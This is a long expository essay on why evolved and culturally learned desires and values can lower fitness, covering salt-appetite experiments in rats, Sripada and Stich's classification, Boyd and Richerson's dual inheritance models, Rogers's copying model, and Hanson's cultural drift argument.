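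Tobacco fits badly with the common alternative explanation that drugs produce the feeling of a great benefit and people chase that feeling. Nicotine is a poison that plants evolved as a defence against the animals that eat them, and 69 per cent of the people in a 2004 study by Joseph DiFranza and colleagues rated inhaling their first cigarette as bad. Nearly three quarters said it had made them not want to smoke again. A craving that grows without much initial pleasure is what we would expect from Berridge and Robinson's theory, though people may also start smoking to please their friends and keep smoking to avoid withdrawal.

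### Detectors set for safety

Some desires and aversions regularly go wrong even when they work exactly as selection shaped them. The psychologist John Garcia found that a rat that eats a distinctively flavoured food and then has an upset stomach will avoid that food afterwards. Most learning by association takes many repetitions, with the two events close together in time. But Sripada and Stich (2004), in *Evolution, culture, and the irrationality of the emotions*, report that Garcia's rats need only a single bout of illness, even if it comes as much as 12 hours after the meal. The aversion is to the food's taste and smell, not its appearance. People acquire such aversions too, and about 30 per cent of Americans report having one.

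Many of the foods are harmless. Someone who eats prawns in the evening and comes down with a stomach virus in the night may be unable to face prawns for years. The reason for such a sensitive mechanism is that its two possible mistakes have very different costs. Let p be the probability that the food caused the illness, c the cost of giving up a harmless food, and H the harm from eating a poisonous one again. Avoiding the food is better on average if

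pH > (1 − p)c

which is the same as p > c/(c + H). Suppose that H is 99 times as large as c. Then the animal should avoid the food whenever there is more than a 1 per cent chance that it was to blame. If the chance is 5 per cent, 95 out of every 100 aversions will be mistaken, at a total cost of 95c. The other five will save 495c. The animal is wrong nearly every time and is still much better off than one that waits for more evidence.

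Sripada and Stich use this case to distinguish a learning mechanism from the particular aversions it produces. The mechanism may raise fitness even if most of the aversions lower it slightly. Whether to call one of these aversions maladaptive depends on what alternative the animal had. Avoiding the prawns is maladaptive compared with eating and enjoying them, but an animal that cannot tell whether the virus or the prawns made it ill cannot drop only the mistaken aversions.

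### Rats that want what disgusted them

If all learned desires depended on past rewards, an animal's motives would always lag behind its needs. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, found a desire that does not lag at all. (This Robinson is Mike Robinson, and the co-author of the 1998 paper is Terry Robinson.)

Researchers trained 12 rats with metal levers that slid out of the cage wall. When one lever appeared, a tube delivered water about three times as salty as the sea into the rat's mouth. The rats gaped in disgust and soon learned to turn away from the lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall. A different lever came before sugar water, and the rats approached and nibbled it. A third lever predicted neither liquid.

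After at least 50 pairings of each lever with its taste, the researchers injected the rats, which had never been short of sodium, with two drugs that made their bodies respond as if they badly lacked it. The next day the levers appeared again, at first with nothing to drink. The rats went up to the salt lever as soon as it came out, and sniffed, grasped and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day, although they had only ever experienced a disgusting taste after it and had not yet tasted salt since the injections. Their behaviour towards the other two levers hardly changed, so the injections had not simply made them more active. When the researchers later gave them the salt water, the rats' faces showed mostly pleasure. Five days after that, when their sodium was back to normal, the lever had lost most of its attraction.

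Robinson and Berridge explain this with a formula for the pull that a cue exerts at the moment the animal meets it:

Ṽ(sₜ) = (rₜ + log κ) + γV(sₜ₊₁)

Here rₜ is the value the animal has learned to expect from the cue, κ stands for the present state of its brain and body, and the last term is the value of what comes later, reduced by γ for the delay. If nothing has changed since training, κ is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the cue keeps its learned value. Suppose that the learned value is −2 and nothing comes later. If κ rises to 20, its natural logarithm is about 3, so the cue's value becomes about +1 and the rat approaches without having learned anything new. This describes the reversal but does not explain why only the salt lever gained value. To explain that, κ has to apply specifically to salt, and the rat has to remember that this lever meant a salty taste and not merely a bad one.

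Sodium may be especially well suited to this kind of motive. An animal that runs short of it releases hormones that act on the brain, and it can recognise sodium by taste. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* reports that losing either the bodily signal or the taste impairs the appetite. Thiamine provides neither the signal nor the taste. Wild animals often run short of sodium. Robinson and Berridge cite a report that elephants in Kenya follow the smell of smoke back to salty rocks in a volcanic cave.

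Earlier experiments that Robinson and Berridge cite also limit what one can conclude from the 12 rats. In those experiments, rats newly short of sodium failed to take actions that would have got them salt. They seemed to choose by remembering how good the result had been, and they changed their choices only after tasting salt again. So a rat's attraction to a cue may change at once while its decisions remain out of date.

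An attraction can arise when the body needs something and still be directed at an object that doesn't meet the need. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009) describes rats that had tasted salt mixed with something sour or bitter. When the rats became short of sodium, they sought out and drank the sour or bitter liquid even though it no longer contained any salt.

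Dopamine's role is also uncertain. In other rats, Robinson and Berridge found that activity in the brain's reward circuits rose most when the salt lever appeared while the rats lacked sodium. But *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens, one of the main regions involved, left rats' appetite for salt unchanged. This uncertainty affects the theory linking the lever experiment to addiction, but not the behaviour observed in the experiment. Robinson and Berridge suggest that if a change in the brain can turn disgust into desire, it could make craving for something already pleasant far stronger. This is an argument by analogy, because the injections created a need that salt would have met, and there is no such need for cocaine.

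### Sripada and Stich's grid

Sripada and Stich offer a way to classify these failures. They focus on value structures, their term for a person's goals, norms and values, which help determine what makes her angry, afraid or disgusted. They trace the contents of these structures to genes, individual learning and culture, meaning what people learn from one another. Each source can fail through inertia, when something that once served fitness persists after conditions have changed, or through inevitable misfire, when a mechanism that works well on the whole produces some bad results. This gives six combinations, of which Sripada and Stich discuss four. They omit the other two for lack of space, but cases described above fit there.

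| Source | Inertia | Inevitable misfire |
|---|---|---|
| Genes | Phobias, such as a fear of enclosed spaces that keeps people out of lifts | Left empty. Reed warblers feeding a cuckoo chick would fit |
| Individual learning | Left empty. Rats pressing a lever for pellets they will not eat would fit | Aversions to harmless foods |
| Culture | Readiness to answer insults with violence where police have made it unnecessary | Taboos on nourishing foods |

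The warblers belong under misfire because cuckoos are nothing new to them. Their rule of feeding whatever begs loudly in the nest works in most nests but fails in some. The jewel beetles belong under inertia because they encountered no bottles until people began throwing them away. The pilots belong there too. Addiction is harder to place. The drug acts on a system that genes built, but the lighter and the street corner attract the smoker because of what she has learned. Sripada and Stich expect such mixtures and do not claim that the three sources work separately.

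Sripada and Stich argue against the view, which they attribute to sociobiologists and human behavioural ecologists, that evolution makes maladaptive mental dispositions unlikely. Inertia is better evidence against this view than the mistaken food aversions in the table. Someone who holds the view could accept every one of those aversions and reply that the mechanism behind them is still the best one available. That reply does not work for a fear that once kept people out of deep caves and now keeps them off the underground. However, Sripada and Stich do not show that people with phobias leave fewer descendants, but infer it from how much the fears restrict people's lives.

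The two kinds of failure also differ in how they might end. A habit can fade once the animal presses the lever and tastes what comes out, and an inherited fear can weaken over many generations if people who have it leave fewer descendants. Misfires would continue even if the world stopped changing, because selection does not favor removing a mechanism that is wrong 95 times in 100 as long as the benefit from the other five outweighs the harm from the mistakes.

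## How can culture spread values that lower fitness?

Because people learn values from others besides their parents, a value can spread even though its holders have fewer children. The anthropologist Robert Boyd and the ecologist Peter Richerson have spent decades working out when this can happen. Their theory is called dual inheritance theory because people inherit genes from their parents and also inherit beliefs, skills and values from anyone they learn from.

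### A second system of inheritance

Sripada and Stich use "inheritance system" to mean any process that makes individuals resemble those who came before them. Tall people tend to have tall children because they pass on genes, and Mormons tend to have Mormon children because they pass on beliefs. They use "cultural parent" to mean the person someone learns from. When people learn values from others, the values they pass on most often become more common, much as genes do.

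Cultural inheritance also differs from genetic inheritance. People get their genes from two parents at conception, but they can learn their culture from dozens of people and still change their minds at forty. They also often try to improve on what they have learned, whereas mutations arise regardless of whether they are useful.

Unlike genes, much of culture passes between people who are not parent and child, and according to Boyd and Richerson's *Culture, Adaptation, and Innateness*, this is the difference that matters most for fitness. People with many children often have many pupils too, because parents teach their own children. But the two goals conflict when what makes someone influential also leaves her with a smaller family. *Maladaptive ideas*, by Collins, quotes an example from another of Boyd and Richerson's books, in which beliefs that help someone become an educated professional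 can spread even if they limit her reproduction, because educated professionals have high status.

A deliberately simplified model shows what such a value needs in order to spread. Suppose that each child has one parent and learns her attitude to work and family from one person. With probability v that person is her parent, and with probability 1 − v it is someone else. Adults who are devoted to a demanding career have a fraction s fewer children than other adults. But they have w times the usual weight as teachers, so a child who learns from a non-parent is w times as likely to learn from any one of them as from any one of the others. While this devotion is rare, its share of the population grows or shrinks each generation by a factor of

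v(1 − s) + (1 − v)w

and it spreads if this is greater than 1. The first term counts the holders' own children who learn from them, and the second counts other people's children.

If s is 0.3 and w is 2, holders have 30 per cent fewer children and twice the usual influence. When 70 per cent of learning is from parents, the factor is 0.49 + 0.60 = 1.09, so the value spreads. At 90 per cent, the factor is 0.63 + 0.20 = 0.83, so it dies out. With this s and w, the value spreads if less than about 77 per cent of learning is from parents.

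The condition can also be written as

(1 − v)(w − 1) > vs

which shows that learning from non-parents is not enough. If holders have only the usual influence, w is 1 and the left-hand side is zero, so the value cannot spread however little children learn from their parents. Its holders must attract more than their share of other people's children. For celibates, s is 1, and each of them has to win more than one such child on average. Boyd and Richerson mention the Shakers, a celibate American sect, as one that failed to recruit followers.

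In the example where the value spreads, it stops spreading when 30 per cent of the population hold it, because holders increasingly compete with one another for pupils as they become more common. There are then 9 per cent fewer births than if nobody held the value. Real people learn from many others and reconsider what they learned, and the number of children someone has is only a rough guide to the number of her later descendants. So the figures show that a value that lowers fitness can spread, but not how often this happens.

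### Whom people copy

The model assumes that some people have extra influence. Boyd, Richerson and their colleagues explain this by asking how a learner should choose whom to copy. Sometimes she can try the options and keep the one that works best. When that would take too long, use too many resources or be too dangerous, she can use a marker, such as how admired a person is or how common a practice is.

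Prestige bias is the tendency to copy people who are admired or successful. Suppose a young man wants to hunt as well as the best hunter in his band. He doesn't know whether the hunter succeeds because of his arrows, his early starts or the prayers he says before leaving, so he copies all three. If the arrows and early starts help enough, he does better than someone who works everything out alone, even if the prayers waste an hour a day. Selection can therefore favour prestige bias even though the bias also spreads useless or harmful practices. Someone who copies an admired woman's methods of work may also adopt her views on family size.

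Conformist bias is the tendency to adopt the common variant more often than its share of the population would predict. Suppose a learner watches three people, chosen at random, and does what most of them do. If 60 per cent of adults fish in the better of two places, she will choose it about 65 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent if she copied one person at random. The rule especially helps newcomers, because what most people do in a place often suits that place. But if only 40 per cent of adults fish in the better spot, the rule lowers her chance of choosing it to about 35 per cent. According to Sripada and Stich, mathematical models show that conformist bias can spread maladaptive variants when the environment changes fast or when people are very bad at working things out for themselves.

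Conformity also makes it hard for rare values to spread. If 5 per cent of people hold a value, the learner who follows the majority of three people has less than a 1 per cent chance of adopting it. A rare value that lowers fitness would usually need some other advantage, such as being held by prestigious people, to become common. Once it was common, conformity would help to preserve it.

Sripada and Stich admit that direct evidence for these biases is limited. The best evidence they cite is a survey of some 3,000 articles on how innovations such as new farming methods spread. Its findings are consistent with a large role for both biases, and the articles include many cases in which people adopted something harmful because they could not judge it for themselves. Sripada and Stich expect the biases to matter even more for values, since a farmer can plant one field with a new seed and compare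 the harvests, but nobody can raise the same child in two ways. Boyd and Richerson make a similar point about choosing a husband or dividing one's time between work and family, and note that people seldom depart far from custom in these choices.

### The price of credulity

Boyd and Richerson argue that selection could not have produced people who copy what is useful and reject what is harmful, because people would then have to give up most of what they gain from learning.

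Their main example is the kayak. Hunters in the North American Arctic needed a boat fast enough to get close to seals. Some of their kayaks weighed less than 15 kilograms, yet they were safe in rough, freezing seas, and a hunter could sustain a speed of up to 7 knots. A builder must choose the frame, the joints, the kind of animal skin and the season in which to take it. Even ten such choices with four options each would allow more than a million designs. A young man who sees his father's and cousins' kayaks can try one or two changes, but he cannot test a million designs, and a bad one may drown him.

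Boyd and Richerson think the design came from many people over many generations, each of whom copied nearly everything and improved a little. This works only if learners accept far more than they can check. *On the Dynamics of Human Behavior* (Nunn, 2022) gives an even clearer example from cooking. In most of Latin America, cooks traditionally boil dried maize with limestone or ash, which lets the body absorb more of the little niacin in maize and so prevents the disease pellagra. The cooks did not know this. A cook who refused to add ash until she had a good reason would have risked illness, but she had no more reason to add it than to perform a useless ritual.

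Natural selection can build a reliable test for a problem that people have faced everywhere for millions of years, such as avoiding mating with close relatives, but not for judging kayaks, because most people never needed them and conditions changed too fast. People must judge kayaks with the same tests they use for lamps, marriage customs and cures for malaria. Boyd and Richerson describe a trade-off between accuracy and generality, in which a given amount of built-in knowledge can make a way of learning very accurate in a few situations or roughly right in many. Selection could make people more suspicious of what they learn from others, but they would then reject useful practices along with harmful ones.

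Some researchers doubt that people are so credulous. In *Studying culture from an evolutionary psychological perspective*, Nettle and Heintz describe an alternative view, epistemic vigilance, in which people judge how plausible a claim is and how competent and trustworthy the speaker seems. If people mostly follow simple rules about whom to copy, false claims should spread easily when prestigious people make them or most people believe them. Vigilant people should reject such claims unless the claims are especially compelling or suit their own purposes. Nettle and Heintz say researchers have not settled which view is right.

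Vigilance would weaken Boyd and Richerson's argument most where people already know something about the subject. A hunter who hears that a leaking boat is a good one can see that it is not, but he has much less evidence for judging whether a man should marry late. A value that lowers fitness might also be convenient for those who adopt it, and vigilance would then do little to stop it from spreading.

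### Rogers's model

Boyd and Richerson's argument depends on copying being useful on average. In *Does Biology Constrain Culture?* (1988), the anthropologist Alan Rogers showed that copying can spread through a population without leaving it any better off.

Rogers imagined a species, the snerdwump, whose environment is always in one of two states, each calling for a different behaviour. The right behaviour adds b to a snerdwump's fitness and the wrong one subtracts b. In each generation, something disturbs the environment with probability u, after which it is equally likely to be in either state.

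Some snerdwumps learn for themselves. They always find the right behaviour, but the effort costs them a fraction c of the benefit, so their net gain is b(1 − c). Others copy a random member of the previous generation. If copying costs nothing and a share p of the population copies, the average gain from copying is

b(1 − p)(1 − u) / [1 − p(1 − u)]

Suppose that b is 1, c is 0.5 and u is 0.2. A snerdwump that learns for itself gains 0.5. The first copier gains 0.8, because everyone it might copy has checked the environment only one generation earlier. Copying therefore spreads, but as it does, snerdwumps increasingly copy other copiers, and their information gets older. When three quarters of them copy, the gain from copying has fallen to 0.5 and copying stops spreading. The average gain is now 0.5, the same as before any snerdwump copied.

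The snerdwumps' behaviour has changed, however. At first it always suited their environment, but now a quarter of the copiers, or about 19 per cent of the population, behave in the wrong way. Copiers make up for these mistakes by avoiding the effort of learning for themselves. Rogers used the model to argue against the claim that cultural behaviour should tend to raise fitness because selection produced the capacity for culture. Boyd and Richerson call this claim the argument from natural origins.

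The result depends on several assumptions, most of which Rogers listed himself. Snerdwumps do not favour successful individuals or useful behaviours when they copy. They never improve on what they copy, so copied information can only go out of date. They also copy when they could easily learn for themselves. Finally, the benefit of a behaviour does not depend on how many others adopt it, so Rogers thought the model a poor guide to social behaviour, and many human values concern social behaviour.

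Rogers thought most people would agree that culture has raised average human fitness, since it let humans live in places where their primate ancestors could not. If so, human culture must break at least one of these assumptions. The most important exception is probably that people improve what they copy. If each generation makes the kayak slightly better, those who copy it get the improvements as well as the old information. Imitating successful people more than others should also raise fitness, provided that success goes with fitness. But if people admire those who have small families, as in the model of the demanding career, imitating them more could lower fitness.

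Rogers's model also shows why learned behaviour may lag behind changing conditions. Nunn works through a version in which conditions change once and then stay the same. If four fifths of each generation copy the one before, the share who follow the old practice shrinks by a fifth each generation. About half the population still follow it after three generations, and about a tenth after ten.

### Insults at Michigan

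The best-known example of this kind of delay, which Sripada and Stich call cultural inertia, comes from the American South. According to Richerson and Boyd's *Culture Is Essential*, the homicide rate there between 1865 and 1915 was ten times the present rate for the whole United States. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen attributed the South's violence to a culture of honour, in which a man must answer insults with force to keep his reputation. Anthropologists have found such cultures in many parts of the world, often among herders in remote places. Thieves can easily drive off a herd, so where there are no police to stop them, a reputation for fighting back helps protect it. Nisbett and Cohen argued that settlers from herding families, including the Scotch-Irish, brought these values to the South. Herding has since almost disappeared there, and the police now protect property.

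Nisbett and Cohen tested whether the values had survived among white male students at the University of Michigan. Some were northerners, and others had spent most of their lives in the South. As each student walked down a hallway, a large man working with the researchers bumped into him and called him an "asshole". Two observers pretending to work in the hall rated his reaction. Most of the southerners seemed more angry than amused, while the northerners tended to seem more amused.

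In a second experiment, students gave saliva samples before and after the walk. The researchers told them the samples were for measuring blood sugar, but actually measured cortisol, a hormone associated with stress, and testosterone, which is associated with aggression and dominance. Both rose much more in the southerners who had been insulted than in the northerners.

All the students lived in the same university town, so their present surroundings cannot easily explain the difference. This is good evidence that the southerners had brought something with them from home. But Nisbett and Cohen could not randomly assign men to grow up in the South, and southerners who choose a northern university may differ from other southerners. The experiments also measured anger and hormones, not violence or numbers of children, so they do not show that a quick temper lowers fitness today.

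Nor do they show why the values have lasted in the South. Sripada and Stich think people there still pass on a code that suited their ancestors. But as Nettle and Heintz point out, breaking a social norm also harms the person who breaks it. If a man's neighbours still despise anyone who ignores an insult, he may do better to get angry even though he has no cattle to protect. Following the code would then not be maladaptive for him, even though it would be out of date for the region as a whole.

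### Forbidden foods

A culture of honour was probably useful once, but other values may have been harmful from the start. Sripada and Stich give food taboos as an example, and take their explanation from an unpublished manuscript by the anthropologists Daniel Fessler and Carlos Navarrete.

On this account, a taboo may begin when someone falls ill after a meal and comes to find one of the foods disgusting. The food is often harmless, as the experiments on rats suggested. Other people see her disgust and come to share it. When the aversion is still rare, it spreads mainly if others admire her. A chief who dislikes eels might start a taboo without ever having been ill. Once most people avoid the food, the rest conform. Finally, people come to regard eating it as wrong, not merely unpleasant, and they punish those who eat it.

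The pattern of taboos around the world gives this some support. Forbidden foods vary enormously between societies, but people within a society largely agree on them. Boyd, Richerson and their colleagues found in mathematical models that if people judged foods for themselves, or copied only what worked when they tried it, migration between groups would gradually erase these differences. Conformist bias can maintain them, because newcomers and their children adopt the local rule. Sripada and Stich call this a circumstantial case. It is weak support here because it suggests that conformity keeps taboos in place, but not that the taboos lower fitness.

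To show that a food taboo lowers fitness, researchers would need to know what else people had to eat. A taboo on eels does little harm in a village with plenty of other fish, but a great deal in a famine. They would also need to know what happens to people who break the taboo. If a woman's neighbours would drive her out for eating eels, she may be better off going hungry. Obeying the taboo would then raise her fitness, even if everyone would have more children without it.

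### Old psychology or culture?

Many evolutionary psychologists agree that people often behave in maladaptive ways today, but they attribute this to mismatch rather than culture. Tooby and Cosmides suggested that many differences between societies might not be learned from other people at all. They compared the mind to a jukebox that contains the same records everywhere but plays a different one depending on where it is. They called these differences evoked culture, and used the term epidemiological culture for differences that arise as people learn from one another. Nettle and Heintz, who are sympathetic to their approach, point out that the jukebox was a deliberately extreme thought experiment. They think nearly all culture involves both processes. A child speaks Swahili because the people around her do, but she can learn it only because she has the mental abilities needed to learn any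 language.

*Not by Genes Alone* (Richerson and Boyd, 2004) argues that the features that make culture useful also lead to lasting maladaptation, and gives low fertility in modern societies as a major example. In *The Intertwined Roles of Genes and Culture in Human Evolution* (2009), the anthropologist William Irons objects that Richerson and Boyd attribute too much harm to culture. He agrees that low fertility is maladaptive but thinks mismatch with modern conditions may explain it just as well. He says they would need more cases of widespread, long-lasting maladaptive behaviour to support their theory strongly, since modern conditions could not explain those cases.

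Richerson and Boyd offer belief in witchcraft as an example of a cultural belief that lowers fitness. They describe the Gebusi of New Guinea, who killed so many of their own people as witches that they nearly died out. Irons finds this example persuasive, but the Gebusi are one small group. He suggests that elsewhere, accusing a rival of witchcraft may be a good way to get rid of them, and the accuser may gain power and resources and leave more descendants. Killing innocent people is unjust, but that doesn't make it maladaptive for the killers. Irons claims only that Richerson and Boyd have not shown that witchcraft beliefs usually lower fitness. He doesn't claim to have shown that they usually raise it.

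He mainly complains that hardly anyone had collected data specifically to test the theory, although he thinks his criticisms probably aren't fatal to it. He also warns that people may not live by the values they profess. The anthropologist Lee Cronk found that the Mukogodo of Kenya say they prefer sons but treat their daughters better. In the model of the demanding career, s therefore has to be estimated from what people do, because a value that people praise but ignore doesn't reduce the number of children they have.

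The disagreement is partly about the cause. Prestige bias is an evolved tendency. Copying the best hunter in a band may have served fitness well, while copying a celebrity with no children may not, so an evolutionary psychologist could describe the second case as old psychology in new conditions. But if Boyd and Richerson are right, harmful values should also spread in conditions that people have lived in for a very long time, which mismatch alone gives no reason to expect, because even then learners cannot check most of what they copy.

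The clearest test would be to follow a value as it spread through a traditional society whose way of life had not recently changed. Researchers would have to show that people who adopted the value left fewer descendants than similar people who freely rejected it, and that it spread mainly from admired people to other people's children. If such values appeared only after living conditions changed, mismatch would be the better explanation.

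Migrants provide an easier test, because they share their neighbours' surroundings but learned their habits elsewhere. If present conditions evoke people's behaviour, migrants should soon behave like the people around them. Nunn describes a study by the economist David Atkin of Indians who moved to another state. They kept many of the food preferences of the state they had left, even though those foods were often more expensive in their new home. The most affected migrants ate 7 per cent fewer calories than they would have with local tastes. This is hard to explain by present conditions alone, but the migrants may have grown fond of the food they ate as children without learning that taste from other people. Atkin also measured calories rather than descendants, so the study does not show whether these preferences lowered fitness.

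## Do large societies filter out harmful values less well?

People who can't check most of what they copy will sometimes adopt values that lower their fitness. How common these values become depends partly on how fast they disappear. Filtering is any process that removes them. A person may notice that a practice is going badly and give it up. Her relatives and neighbours may talk or shame her out of it. Or the group that holds the value may shrink, break up or join a more successful group, and the value may disappear as a result.

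The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Our Big Oops* that this last kind of filtering has almost stopped because groups now fail so rarely, and that the shared values of rich, peaceful societies are becoming maladaptive as a result. To judge his argument, we need to know how well each kind of filtering worked in the past and how well it works now.

### Personal judgement

Most early models of social learning followed a single trait. Enquist and Ghirlanda (2007), in *Evolution of social learning does not explain the origin of human cumulative culture*, followed many at once, because human culture consists of many traits. In their model, individuals who copy pick up harmful traits along with useful ones, and the harmful ones accumulate until a greater ability to copy no longer gives an advantage. Copying becomes beneficial if individuals can recognise and drop the harmful traits, a process Enquist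 and Ghirlanda call adaptive filtering.

Rogers's snerdwumps show how much this can matter. With the figures used earlier, they gained 0.5 on average whether or not any of them copied. *Model 18*, a tutorial that rebuilds his model, adds a way of learning that does raise the average. One such method is to copy first and learn for oneself only if the copied behaviour turns out to be wrong. If all snerdwumps do this and notice every mistake, copying gives them the right behaviour nine times in ten, and they gain 1. The tenth time, they learn for themselves and gain 0.5. Their average gain therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.95.

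The improvement depends on how often snerdwumps notice the mistakes. If they notice half of them, about 8 per cent of the population behaves wrongly in the long run. This rises to about 32 per cent if they notice one in ten, and to 50 per cent, the same as chance, if they notice none.

Mistakes about values are hard to notice. In *Innovation Without Feedback Is Drift* (2026), Hanson points out that people see most results of a new tool or business practice quickly and locally, while a change in morals may affect the health of a whole society only after decades or centuries. People also judge a practice by whether it gets them what they want, such as comfort, company or respect. Someone who enjoys a childless life has no reason to think she has made a mistake, so judging practices this way removes maladaptive ones only where people's wants agree with their fitness.

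Wealth can hide a harmful practice. A poor family that gives a tenth of its grain to a shrine will notice the loss in a bad year, while a rich family may never notice it. But the gift also harms the rich family less, so there is less to correct. The effect of a society's size is just as unclear. People in a large society meet more bad ideas, but they can also compare more ways of living, and they have doctors and statisticians who detect harms that no villager could see. Peace probably makes little difference to personal judgement. All of this is conjecture about the direction of the effects, not how large they are.

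### Pressure from kin and neighbours

A woman's relatives, unlike her friends, can raise their own inclusive fitness by encouraging her to have children. If selection gave people some inclination to promote their relatives' reproduction, a woman who spends her days among kin will hear more encouragement to marry and have children than one who spends them among colleagues.

In 2005 the psychologist Lesley Newson and her colleagues proposed that this helps to explain why people in modern societies have small families. Under their kin influence hypothesis, people hear less in favour of large families as relatives make up a smaller share of those they talk to. The norm then weakens as each generation learns from the last, even if nobody argues against having children.

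Newson and her colleagues also ran a role-play experiment in which people gave advice about reproductive decisions, either as a relative or as a friend. Those playing relatives gave advice more favourable to having children. This supports the first step of the hypothesis, although the participants may only have acted out how they think mothers talk. The experiment did not measure births, so it does not show that families shrink when such advice becomes rarer.

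Wealth and peace could further weaken the influence of relatives. A woman can more easily ignore her family's opinions if wages, insurance and the police replace the loans, childcare and protection she would otherwise need from them.

It isn't clear that looser social pressure makes harmful values more common overall, because relatives and neighbours also maintain harmful customs, such as codes of honour or food taboos. Someone who moves to a city where nobody cares about such a custom can drop it. Looser pressure makes both useful and harmful norms easier to abandon, and it is unknown which effect is larger.

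### Selection among groups

Suppose that villages along a river differ in how many families help to repair the flood banks. Let z be the share of families in a village that help, and let w be the village's growth over a generation, divided by the growth of the average village. The average of z then changes each generation by

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

This is the Price equation, named after the geneticist George Price. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, describes it as a general statistical statement that holds for any evolving system. The covariance, Cov(w, z), measures the effect of selection among villages, and is positive if villages with more helpers tend to grow faster. E(wΔz) is the average change within villages, with more weight given to fast-growing ones, and is negative if families gradually stop turning up to help.

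Suppose that w rises by 0.2 for each unit of z. A village where 70 per cent of families help then grows about 4 per cent more than a village where half do. Because this relation is a straight line, the covariance equals the slope multiplied by the variance of z, which measures how much the villages differ. If the variance is 0.04, selection between villages adds 0.2 × 0.04 = 0.008 to the average share of helpers each generation. If change within villages lowers that share by 0.005, the average share still rises by 0.003.

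Now suppose that roads, schools and intermarriage make the villages more alike, and the variance falls to 0.01. Selection then adds only 0.002, and the norm declines by 0.003 a generation even though it is as useful as before. Halving the typical difference between villages is enough to cause this, because the variance depends on the square of the differences.

Wealth and peace reduce the slope. If a flooded village can buy food or expect outside relief, repairing the banks affects its growth less. With a slope of 0.1 and the original variance, selection adds 0.004, which no longer offsets the loss of 0.005.

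The number of people does not appear in the equation. Ten million people can provide plenty of variance if they live in thousands of villages with different norms, but none if they all share the same norms. A large society therefore weakens this kind of filtering only if it replaces many separate groups or makes them alike.

The figures for the villages are invented. Real ones would require records of the norms and growth of many separate societies over several generations. Joseph Soltis, Boyd and Richerson came closer than most in 1995, when they used anthropologists' records to estimate how often groups in New Guinea had died out. Their estimates suggest that selection among groups was slow even among these small societies, which often fought one another.

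Selection among groups would be slow, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose one group in a hundred has a custom that protects it completely from failure. One in ten of the other groups fails each generation, and the surviving groups split to fill the gaps. The custom would still take about 44 generations, or some 1,100 years, to reach half of the groups. A custom that gave only partial protection would take longer. People in a failed group need not die for the custom to spread this way, since they may scatter and adopt the customs of the groups that accept them. If many of them keep their old customs, the spread is slower still.

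### Hanson's argument

Hanson worries about cultural drift, by which he means cultural change that selection does not correct, whether or not it is random. Norms may change by chance, or they may move back towards older human inclinations that farming societies had suppressed. He thinks a return to something like the life of foragers could explain why people now have more leisure, travel and democracy, and less religion, war and fertility.

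Hanson's argument applies to only part of culture. In *Five Slogans Re Cultural Drift* (2026), he writes that every cultural feature has a smallest scale at which it can vary. A firm can change how it pays its staff on its own, and its rivals can see how that turns out, but one couple can't change the age at which their whole society considers it respectable to marry. His argument concerns features of the second kind, which include morals, markers of status and other norms that people follow because everyone around them does.

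He argues that such norms stay adaptive only if cultures vary enough and face enough selection pressure, relative to how fast their environment changes and how fast they drift internally. He thinks all four of these conditions have become much worse over the past 300 years.

| Quantity | Three centuries ago | Now | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety among cultures | Hundreds of thousands of largely separate peasant cultures | A few hundred national cultures, merging into one world elite culture | Many local cultures have plainly merged, but Hanson gives no measure of how far their norms differed |
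| Selection pressure | Frequent war, famine and disease | Cultures hardly ever die | Famine and disease kill a much smaller share of people, but the rate at which cultures failed is largely unknown |
| Environmental change | Population doubled about every thousand years | The world economy doubles about every twenty years | Economists measure growth, but not how fast it changes which norms are adaptive |
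| Internal drift | People respected tradition | People admire those who change morals | Mostly Hanson's reading of history |

In the Price equation, variety is the variance among groups, selection pressure is the slope, and internal drift is the change within groups. Environmental change can alter the slope, or even reverse it if a norm that once helped a group starts to harm it. The equation therefore supports the logic of Hanson's argument that a useful norm can erode when groups become alike and rarely fail, but it doesn't show whether this has happened to any particular norm.

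The New Guinea estimates cast doubt on Hanson's claim that when a peasant culture went wrong, its neighbours quickly replaced it. If group selection usually took many centuries to spread one custom, it cannot have corrected most mistakes quickly, and personal judgement or social pressure must have corrected more of them. Peasants in Europe or China may have faced stronger selection than villagers in New Guinea, but showing this would require similar estimates for them.

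In *Four Culture Fixes*, Hanson uses firms as a present-day example of groups among which he thinks selection still works well. A typical firm decays as it ages, he writes, but firms as a whole improve. Firms that do badly close, and new ones replace them. Hanson's comparison holds societies to a demanding standard, because firms fail far more often than societies ever did.

### Why norms might be changing so fast

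In *Innovation Without Feedback Is Drift*, Hanson says he no longer thinks falling variety, weaker selection and a faster-changing environment are enough to explain how quickly modern culture has decayed. He now gives more weight to people who change norms on purpose. On his account, scientists, engineers and businessmen won great prestige through innovation, so elites in philosophy, politics and the arts began to seek their own innovations to keep their status, but unlike engineers, they had little evidence about which changes worked. Hanson thinks societies could have accepted new machines while keeping most of their older attitudes to marriage, work and religion.

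This historical claim may have part of its chronology wrong. A reader of *Five Slogans Re Cultural Drift* objected that Italian painters were already transforming their art around 1300, centuries before science had such prestige. Attitudes to morals may still have changed later, but the objection suggests that artists didn't need engineers' example to value novelty.

Another reader replied to Hanson with a list of changed norms that people recognized as harmful and corrected without a society having to collapse first. The practice of sending babies to wet nurses spread widely among European families who could afford it, then died out. Reformers ended child labor in factories. Courts that had routinely given divorced mothers custody began to divide it between both parents. Many societies turned against marriage between cousins, whose children have a higher risk of inherited disease.

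The examples show that people can correct shared norms deliberately. This matters because Hanson's argument is strongest if norms are corrected only when groups fail. But most of the reformers were trying to protect children's welfare, which may not raise fitness. Ending child labour probably made children more expensive for their parents, who may have had fewer as a result. The corrections could also be slow. By the reader's own account, wet nursing remained common for a few hundred years.

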